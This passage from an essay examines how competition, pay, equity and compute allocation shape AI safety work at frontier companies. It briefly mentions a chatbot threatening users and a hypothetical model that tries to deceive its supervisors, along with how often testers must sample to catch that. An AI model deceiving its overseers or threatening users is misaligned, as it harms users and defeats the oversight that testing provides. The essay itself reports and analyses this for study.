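Rivalry affects safety through *A*. A firm that reduces its accident costs can win sales from its rivals. This is a gain for the firm but mostly a transfer within the industry, so the firm values safety more than the industry does. For five firms selling close substitutes (*γ*, the model's measure of similarity, is 0.8), Tsoy's formulas give an *A* 3.7 times as large for one firm as for the industry. If *β* is 1, each firm aims for 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise their joint profits.

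Safety training above the level that would maximize the industry's joint profits isn't necessarily too much for society, because those profits leave out harm to consumers. Adding rivals reduces each firm's sales and profits, which can lower total safety training even while it stays above that level.

The provider has the opposite problem, because its training makes all its customers' products safer but it receives only part of the benefit through fees. With a flat subscription and equal bargaining power, it captures half. If *ρ*, which measures how useful its data are to customers, is one half, the formulas imply that it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit, provided customers still do some training themselves. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more data, but they negotiate separately and don't reach that agreement. A provider with many customers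 may still invest so much that the customers do no safety training.

Tsoy covers everyday errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophic risks, which limits how far his results apply to frontier companies' safety research as a whole. He assumes that accidents become predictably less frequent as safety data grow, and that the firm using the AI model pays for them. An accident that harmed millions of people who had never dealt with that firm would violate the second assumption. His analysis also includes only one AI provider, so it doesn't cover the race between frontier companies.

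### Which safety research companies publish

If commercial motives matter, they should affect which kinds of safety research companies do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for relevant words in titles. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at the company, and if it could help developers build models unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They read the titles and abstracts of the 80 resulting papers and put each paper in the category that fitted best.

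| Area | Papers | Commercial motive suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help improve models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows sales for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety and satisfies regulators |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Weak, since limits could make models less useful |

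Honesty in AI systems was also the topic of three papers. Two papers covered designing systems to be safe from the start, and two covered making models forget dangerous knowledge. In one paper, researchers built models designed to misbehave so they could test safety methods on them. No papers covered risks from interactions between AI systems, or keeping a model under control even if it has harmful aims.

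Delaney and colleagues considered reputation, regulation and usefulness as possible motives. They concluded that, without outside money, companies would probably continue to neglect research on deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They also expected companies to favour established feedback methods over speculative ones that might take years to produce results.

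The pattern fits the idea that companies prefer safety research that helps their products, but the evidence is suggestive. The researchers inferred companies' motives instead of observing their decisions, and did not consider the values of staff and leaders. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which the researchers thought might reflect the company's history more than any general incentive. The number of papers is also a poor measure of spending, because one paper can cost far more than another and a company may keep work on hostile inputs secret so that attackers can't learn from it. There seems to be no later count using the same method, so the areas with no papers in mid-2024 may have some now.

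### Whether safety pays for itself

Companies can reasonably reply that profit also encourages safety, because customers don't want dangerous products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique, is the best example of safety work that customers want. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot hurt the company's reputation by threatening users, which a more robust model could have avoided. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption.

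Some products won't sell unless they are safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy without both safety and performance. In their model, *θ* is low or even negative for such products, and competition no longer forces a company to choose between safety and performance. Large customers in medicine or finance might put similar pressure on developers of general-purpose models if they could test what they were buying.

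In the accident example, suppose every dollar spent on safety also brought in 50 cents of extra profit, through capability spillover or a better reputation. Safety would then cost the company half as much, and the most profitable amount for it to spend would rise from nothing to $69 million. If each dollar brought in 90 cents, still less than it cost, the company would spend the full $230 million, even though it bore only a tenth of the loss.

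But the calculation assumes that the same spending pleases customers and prevents the accident. A company can choose among safety projects, and will tend to pick those with the highest return. If work on polite refusals brings in 50 cents per dollar spent and research on power-seeking brings in nothing, the company will fund the work on refusals, even if the research would prevent more harm. Limits on power-seeking could even reduce sales, because an AI system that manages a supply chain is useful partly for how persistently it can pursue goals.

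Customers are no better than managers at noticing a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. Safety evaluations could provide that information, which gives companies a reason to develop them, but companies also have a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that outside testers may also be tempted to make their tests easy if companies prefer to hire lenient testers.

A company's concern for its reputation does less to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent an embarrassing answer from its model. A disaster would hurt the rivals of the company that caused it as well as the company itself, so no company can fully protect itself by being careful.

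Progress in safety can encourage a faster race. In Gan's main case, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their original pace. But companies respond by moving more compute into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%. Requiring every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance more, to 54%. Companies still increase capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, using compute that would have served customers.

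## How salaries draw researchers to the largest companies

Companies racing each other compete for staff as well as customers. Discussions of AI pay often confuse the gap between safety and capability jobs at the same company with the gap between company jobs and those at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Posted salaries show no consistent gap between safety and capability jobs within companies, but junior university researchers earn far less than company staff.

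### Safety and capability jobs at the same company

OpenAI's job listings suggest that safety researchers can expect about the same base salary as capability researchers. In October 2026, the company offered $380,000–500,000 for both *Researcher, Multimodal Safety*, a job studying how models respond to text, images and sound, and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, a job working on the models behind ChatGPT. It offered less, $295,000–445,000, for *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, which involved research into new training methods, and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, which involved automating the company's own research. In June, it had also offered this lower range for two safety jobs, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* and *Researcher, Misalignment Research*.

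One safety job, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), had a lower starting salary, with a range of $250,000–445,000 in May. But OpenAI's *Researcher, Context* (2026), a job improving AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, also started at $250,000 that month, with a maximum of $380,000. By July, OpenAI was offering $380,000–500,000 for what appears to be the same job, so comparing listings from different months can mislead.

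Salaries for Anthropic's safety jobs differ more from each other than from those for its capability jobs. In January 2026, the top salary for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* was $85,000 below the top salary for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a job developing the next generation of models. But Anthropic was offering interpretability researchers up to $135,000 more than pre-training researchers. A few months later, *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and *Research Engineer, Pretraining* had the same salary range. The top salary for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) was much lower, but no lower than for *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, a job training the models that customers use.

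| Anthropic job | January 2026 | March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | $315,000–340,000 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Interpretability | $315,000–560,000 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Pre-training | $340,000–425,000 | $350,000–850,000 |

Anthropic described the January figures as base compensation and the later ones as annual compensation, so part of the rise may come from a change in what it counted. A range as wide as $350,000–850,000 probably covers several levels of seniority, so it is little help in predicting what two equally experienced people would earn.

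The listings leave out a large part of researchers' pay. OpenAI adds equity, plus performance bonuses for eligible employees, and Anthropic adds equity and sometimes incentive pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research institute that studies AI trends, puts the total pay of most researchers at frontier companies at around a million dollars a year. That estimate relies on Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. If it is right, base salary may be half of the total or less. A company could offer safety and capability staff the same base salary and still give capability staff bigger bonuses or more equity. Individual offers may also differ in ways the listings don't show.

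### Company jobs and jobs elsewhere

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do without human help, tries to match company salaries. It promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, and the range in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* is consistent with that. METR was offering much less in April 2025, but the rise wasn't steady, because it had offered research scientists up to $365,000 in May 2024. These listings were also for different jobs.

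Anthropic also recruits in London, where the UK's AI Security Institute is based. In January 2026, Anthropic was offering alignment researchers in London at least £250,000.

| Employer and job | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, multimodal safety | October 2026 | $380,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment, London | January 2026 | £250,000–270,000 |
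| METR, running evaluations | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| METR, earlier listing | April 2025 | $158,000–276,000 |
| METR, research scientist | May 2024 | $158,000–365,000 |
| University postdoc, estimate by Epoch AI | May 2026 | about $50,000 |

The table has no salary figures for the AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it can't show how much pay government researchers give up. Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, lists no salaries on its general careers page.

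METR's listed benefits include retirement contributions and 21 weeks of parental leave but no equity, since a nonprofit has no shares to give. Its top salary of $503,000 is about half of what Epoch AI considers ordinary pay at a frontier company. Most of the gap therefore comes from shares and bonuses.

Postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate, earn about a seventh of the lowest salary in Anthropic's San Francisco job listing for alignment work. The gap is smaller for professors, who earn more.

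### Why the best-paid researchers earn so much

Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year, but doubts that they are hundreds of times better than a postdoc. It applies what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which a small advantage can bring a huge reward when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace it. For example, most people don't know who came second to Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, though he won by only 0.12 seconds.

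AI research meets both conditions. An improvement to the models behind ChatGPT reaches almost a billion people. A company also can't easily make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them, because scarce compute limits how many experiments it can run. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a slightly better one learns something from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn the same two things.

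A small advantage in skill is worth more when the researcher directs more compute. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments, and one candidate would get 3% more value from them than the next best. Hiring her is worth an extra $30 million a year. At a university with $1 million of compute, the same advantage is worth $30,000. If several companies want her, they will bid her pay up towards $30 million, which the university cannot match.

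By the same reasoning, top capability researchers could earn more than top safety researchers even where ordinary salaries are equal. If compute is equally valuable in both kinds of work, a safety researcher who directs a tenth as much of it would bring a tenth of the extra value. Epoch AI doesn't compare the two, and the posted salary ranges don't go high enough to test this.

The race between companies makes a small advantage even more valuable. If the winner could earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, as Epoch AI suggests, a slightly better chance of winning would justify enormous pay. The race might also lead companies to pay researchers more than their work is worth to society. Epoch AI compares this to financial traders spending heavily to be slightly faster than each other.

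High pay may have other causes. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Companies may also overestimate how much individual talent matters. Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, so the superstar effect is a plausible explanation that nobody has tested against the data. The effect also depends on top researchers being rare, because each additional one may add less.

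### Meta's reported offers in 2025

The pay figures for Meta's 2025 hiring campaign are uncertain. Epoch AI mentions "alleged" packages of $100 million meant to attract top researchers from OpenAI. In their *Nature* article *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) write that Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had cofounded a start-up that trained AI systems to use computers. An offer may also differ from what someone eventually earns.

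If the larger figure is accurate, it comes to $62.5 million a year, about a fifth of the estimated $300 million a year for all AI safety staff outside the frontier companies.

Such a package would still be a minor expense for Meta. Sanders and Schneier put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 at $380 billion, an average of $95 billion each. A researcher whose decisions made $95 billion of spending 0.07% more productive would be worth $62.5 million a year.

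### How high pay could weaken safety research

Company salaries make it more expensive for other organisations to employ safety researchers. As a rough illustration, a salary budget that covered ten people at the midpoint of the range in METR's 2024 or 2025 listings would cover only five to seven at the midpoint of its 2026 range. An organisation whose donations grow more slowly than company pay has to employ fewer people or accept that some will leave.

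Researchers move from universities to companies, particularly early in their careers. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 paper by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who built a model from data on nearly seven million papers. The most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

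That ratio compares two very different groups and doesn't show how many people moved. If one veteran in 2,000 left each year, for example, the figure for the young stars would be one in 20. The finding also covers AI researchers in general, and it doesn't show whether salaries, compute or something else attracted those who moved.

If young academics leave universities, fewer people may be left to train new safety researchers. Someone who takes on one doctoral student a year and leaves academia 20 years early will supervise 20 fewer students, although some of those students will find another supervisor. The loss to safety research is smaller if the academic joins a company's safety team, where she may have stronger models to study and junior colleagues to train. But her topics may change, since the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were mostly in areas with a commercial use.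 Sanders and Schneier worry that universities will also lose their role as independent critics of the industry.

Students might choose topics that lead to company jobs, but those topics needn't exclude safety. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* tells applicants that they don't need earlier experience in safety or alignment, so a student could study general machine learning and turn to safety later. But for its misalignment job, OpenAI wanted at least four years' experience in safety, security or a related field. Anthropic wanted applicants for its interpretability job to have done some interpretability work already, so specialising in safety can also lead to a very high salary.

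Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should raise pay for graduate students and postdocs and limit pay growth for the most prominent professors, rather than try to outbid companies for a few stars. They also want universities to protect researchers' intellectual freedom and to promote people for work that benefits the public, such as maintaining free software or advising governments.

Their main reason is that science depends on teams. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011, which found that papers from larger collaborations had more impact. This is a good argument against the idea of the lone genius, but it doesn't refute Epoch AI's explanation, because a large team can do all the work and still depend on whoever chooses its experiments.

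Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities built with the country's national supercomputing centre, as an example of a better approach. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and the model itself. Its developers weren't trying to compete with frontier models, so it is less useful to safety researchers studying dangers that only the most capable models pose.

### Whether pay is the main limit

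Researchers will give up some money for work they value. Sanders and Schneier cite studies showing that people accept salaries about 20% lower for industry research jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that prohibit it. On a $400,000 salary, that is $80,000 a year. A discount that size would offset most of the difference in base salary between METR and OpenAI. It wouldn't keep a postdoc who could earn $350,000 at a company, because staying would mean earning 86% less.

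Capability researchers can also move to safety, and within a company the move doesn't have to lower their base salary. In its agent safety job listing, OpenAI welcomes people who have only recently decided that safety is important. The listing is evidence of demand for such people, but not of how many make the move.

For newcomers, a shortage of jobs seems to be a bigger obstacle than low pay, since training fellowships expected about twice as many graduates in 2026 as the field had jobs in 2025. Raising salaries for existing jobs would not create more jobs, and could reduce the number where budgets are fixed.

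Pay probably matters more for experienced researchers, because companies compete hardest for them and newcomers need them as mentors. But compute matters to them too. If the university in the earlier example matched the company's salary, the researcher would still have only a thousandth of the compute, and she might reasonably turn the offer down.

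## How shares in the company make it costly to object or leave

Employees of frontier companies get much of their pay in shares. They lose some of these if they leave, and the rest are worth more when the company does well. A researcher who thinks a model isn't ready for release could therefore lose money by saying so or by leaving.

### How a grant turns into money

A company usually grants equity when it hires someone and may add more later. A typical grant vests over four years, and often nothing vests in the first six months or year. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait, partly so that new staff would feel freer to take risks.

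The two main kinds of grant are options and restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so the holder gains whatever the share is worth above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share once the employee meets certain conditions.

Options with a high exercise price are very sensitive to the share price. Anthropic's options from 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The average option had therefore gained $81.70, and a 20% fall in the share price would cut that gain by about 20%. If a later hire's options had an exercise price of $60, each would have gained $23, and the same fall would cut that gain by 72%.

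Employees of a private company have no open market for their shares. They depend on tender offers, in which the company or its investors buy shares from staff, and the company decides who may sell and how much. In one such sale, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A larger sale in April 2026 came to about $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the price at which the shares listed seven months later. Colleagues who saw this had good reason to hold on to their own shares, which kept more of their wealth in the company.

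Even after a company goes public, employees usually can't sell all their shares at once because of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period (Financial Express, *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*). Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's annual results for 2026, with further releases after later results in 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two windows, most staff will have to fix the number of shares, price and date of each sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days. These rules reduce insider trading, but they also mean that a researcher who finds a serious fault in a model can't sell her shares before she reports it, so she bears part of any fall in the share price that her report causes.

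The share price depends heavily on the next release, because investors pay for revenue they expect from future models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that customers disliked and to a strong rival from OpenAI. He expected Anthropic's newest model to restore growth.

### What leaving or causing a delay can cost

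Suppose a safety researcher receives a $4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. After two years, half has vested and the share price has tripled, so the unvested half, originally worth $2 million, is now worth $6 million. If she leaves for a nonprofit that pays $250,000 a year, she forfeits the equivalent of 24 years of her new salary. If she stays and her shares vest monthly, she gains $250,000 of shares each month, equal to a year's pay at the nonprofit before tax.

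Unvested equity discourages employees from leaving for nonprofits, universities and government more than it discourages them from joining a competitor. Another frontier company might offer a new grant to replace the old one, so an employee who moved there would lose less.

Her vested and unvested shares are together worth $12 million. Suppose that delaying a release for more testing would lower the share price by 5%, while a serious accident would halve it. The delay would cost her $600,000 and the accident $6 million. If she considered only her own wealth, she would favour a delay that cut the chance of an accident by more than 10 percentage points. A delay that cut it by five points would lose her money on average, however much harm the accident did to people outside the company.

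Few employees can change a release date on their own, so most can ignore how their work affects their own shares. But a tester who delays a launch also puts her colleagues' wealth at risk, which may make her less willing to insist on the delay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who resign ordinarily lose their unvested equity, but OpenAI also threatened equity that people had already earned. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

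OpenAI's staff then held profit participation units, which were claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. The rules of the holding company that issued them allowed OpenAI to cancel a former employee's vested units. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in tender offers, so it could leave people with units they had no practical way to sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. The New York Times later reported that he had vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and was prepared to lose it. His online comments about what he had given up helped publicize the terms.

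OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He said the provision should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed by it and hadn't known about it. Piper then reported on internal documents, including the holding company's founding papers from April 2023, which contained the cancellation powers. Altman had signed those papers, though he may not have read the clauses. OpenAI had also given some departing employees only seven days to sign and pushed back when they asked for more time.

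Within days, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the clause bound both sides. In June, CNBC reported that former employees would also be able to sell in tender offers on the same terms as current ones.

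OpenAI seems never to have carried out the threat. The threat could still have kept people quiet, and there would be no record of what they would otherwise have said.

The case led to changes elsewhere. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking frontier AI companies not to enforce non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and not to retaliate by withholding vested equity. A month later, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to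 regulators.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop staff who assess or manage safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Such laws help employees who report a danger and want to keep their jobs, but they do little for those who resign in protest, because people who resign still lose their unvested shares.

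### What Anthropic's listing revealed

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, shows how much its staff have at stake. On 30 September, holders of its options had $119 billion in paper gains, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to VCCircle. Gains on all outstanding options had been $98 billion three months earlier.

If all option holders left, they would forfeit roughly $46 billion, the difference between the September figures. Divided equally among Anthropic's 5,300 employees, that would be $8.7 million each, more than the researcher in the illustration would lose. The real distribution is very unequal. Anthropic granted its chief financial officer 14 million options in 2024, worth about $1 billion at the planned listing price, and people who joined early did far better than those who joined late. The $46 billion also leaves out restricted stock units, on which IBTimes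 UK reports $23.7 billion in accounting costs still to come.

Outside firms have tried to estimate how many employees became rich. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 non-founder employees had at least $100 million in equity. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Both estimates come from models based on public information, and Reuters could not verify them.

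Even small changes in the company's prospects matter to people with this much equity. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after news of slower third-quarter growth. A fall of that size in the share price would reduce option holders' gains by about $5 billion.

Much less is public about OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, wrote that its listing was expected in 2027. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Many of them had therefore already turned some of their equity into cash.

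### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. He wrote in his resignation post that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He said he had left after four months, and that staff had to stay for six before any of their equity vested.

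Giving up the equity made that denial more believable, because a marketing stunt would normally benefit the person taking part in it. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned from other companies, particularly Google, after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. But Coxon still had a financial interest, because he owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares might rise if Anthropic lost customers and fall if the public turned against the whole industry. The value of the grant he gave up isn't public.

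Coxon worried about what competition would lead Anthropic to do, but he didn't accuse it of having already compromised on safety. He said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was still an employee when he said this, so equity doesn't silence everyone, although a senior researcher whom the company would hate to lose can probably speak more freely than a new one.

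### Evidence from other industries

No published study seems to have tested whether equity changes the safety judgments of people at frontier companies. A good test would compare how staff with different amounts of unvested equity rate the risks of the same model, or check whether staff raise more concerns just after a large part of a grant vests. Only the companies have the data for this. Studies of other industries offer only analogies, and most look at chief executives, who have far more influence over the share price than a researcher does.

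The analogy is strongest for the effect on leaving. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied US companies that let options vest early to avoid an accounting charge. Early vesting removed a reason for chief executives to stay, and the proportion who left voluntarily rose from 6% to 19%. The charge was unrelated to whether the executives wanted to leave, so unvested equity had probably been keeping some of them from leaving.

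Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those that gave more were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. The companies may have been buying silence, but the link could have other causes. Accounting fraud is also easier to recognise than an unsafe AI model, and employees who aren't sure that anything is wrong can more easily justify saying nothing.

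Evidence is mixed on whether paying executives in stock options leads companies to take more risks. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more product safety problems at companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options. Options may encourage risk because the holder shares in the gains from a gamble but can't lose more than the option is worth. However, *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found little sign that companies took fewer risks after new accounting rules led them to cut back on options. The link in the first study may exist because companies that plan to take risks choose to pay in options.

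Edmans, Fang and Lewellen reported in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies slowed the growth of research and other investment in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. Leaders of an AI company might similarly be less willing to postpone a release just before they could sell shares. Scheduling sales in advance weakens that motive, because leaders can't choose a date to suit the news, but doesn't remove it, because they still know when their sales are due.

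### How equity can pay for independence and safety research

An equity grant that makes an employee reluctant to leave can eventually give her enough money to go. In the illustration, the researcher owns $6 million of vested shares. If she could sell them, they would cover the nonprofit salary for 24 years, ignoring tax and investment returns, and she would never need another job in the industry. Kokotajlo kept his equity after OpenAI changed its terms, and later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used.

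Employees can also pay others to do safety research. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches gifts of equity, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could reach $53 billion.

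These are mostly promises, and employees choose the causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement seeking the most effective ways to do good. Global health and animal welfare charities also expect a share. Some gifts will first go into funds that pay out later on the donor's advice. If just 4% of the $76 billion reached AI safety organisations over ten years, they would receive about $300 million a year, which matches a rough estimate of the current cost of all safety staff outside the frontier companies.

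Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges aren't binding, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out. Each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing.

Anthropic has separately put about 847 million shares, just under 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at $83 a share. The board may add another 2% of all shares each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the contribution among the costly things the company had done for safety, according to thezvi's summary of his public reply to a critic. That description seems generous. Anthropic has suggested uses including donations to nonprofits,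 direct payments to groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Safety research could qualify, but Anthropic hasn't promised it any particular amount. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so other shareholders bear little cost until the fund sells shares or gives them away.

| Source of money | Estimated value | Known payments |
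|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | No public total |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | No public total |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | No public total |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | None reported; $200 million committed to study AI's effects on workers |

Anthropic has also given $50 million to the city of San Francisco, but not from the fund. The amount that has gone to safety research so far isn't public. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so large gifts may take a while to arrive.

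An employee who plans to donate all her shares still has an incentive to protect their price, because her chosen causes will receive more if the shares are worth more. Donation matching strengthens this incentive. If the researcher in the illustration had pledged her grant at three to one, her unvested $6 million would bring $24 million to charity, enough to pay a safety researcher $250,000 a year for 96 years. She would give up all of it by resigning. An employee who cares about safety could reasonably decide to stay for that reason, even if she had doubts about the company's next model.

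Pledging shares to charity may also give employees more say in how the company is run. Anthropic has a special class of shares for employees that votes only on certain matters, and thezvi reports that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged. Employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

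Outside researchers who receive this money will also have a financial interest in the share price. A nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models and whose main donors hold Anthropic shares would have less to spend if its findings lowered the price. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy when it funded the survey by Grace and colleagues, already has a link of this kind. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

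## How computing power is divided inside a company

Safety researchers at frontier companies can study stronger models than they could elsewhere. How much they learn depends on how many chips they get, and they compete for those chips with colleagues who train new models or serve customers.

### Why safety research needs compute

A single answer from a model takes very little computing power, but safety experiments can need a great many answers. If a model tries to deceive its supervisors once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. She would need to run 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance.

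Alignment researchers can need much more compute, because they often have to retrain a model each time they change their method. They can use less by working on a small model, but the method may fail on a large one, and they won't know until they try it there.

Training a frontier model usually takes more compute than safety research does. Anthropic made the same point about its own safety spending, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A company that gives safety research a small share of its compute is therefore not necessarily neglecting it. A list of promising safety experiments that researchers had to abandon for lack of chips would be better evidence of neglect, but no company seems to publish one.

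### How a company hands out chips

Frontier companies commit to chips long before they use them. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The total is therefore roughly fixed in any one quarter, so extra chips for one group have to come from another.

The best public account of how a company divides its chips is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article that draws on people who described OpenAI's procedure. It reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers who had a new project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their budget, and senior executives decided whether they got it. Anthropic treats its chips as one pool for all uses, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how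 it decides to divide them.

Whoever allocates compute has to compare very different requests, such as serving customers and doing safety research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, so it earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent serving them. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has. At that average rate, moving $1 million of compute from customers to safety research would reduce revenue by almost $7 million.

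The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company could cut its least profitable sales first. Even so, a product team can estimate what its request is worth, and executives will soon see whether the estimate was right. A safety team can rarely give executives such an estimate or a quick way to check it.

Capability researchers can argue that the company will have no revenue later without their work, even if they can't promise any this quarter. Anthropic claims in its prospectus, as thezvi reads it, that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. So a safety team that asks for some of the capability researchers' chips is asking leaders to risk the work they believe the business depends on.

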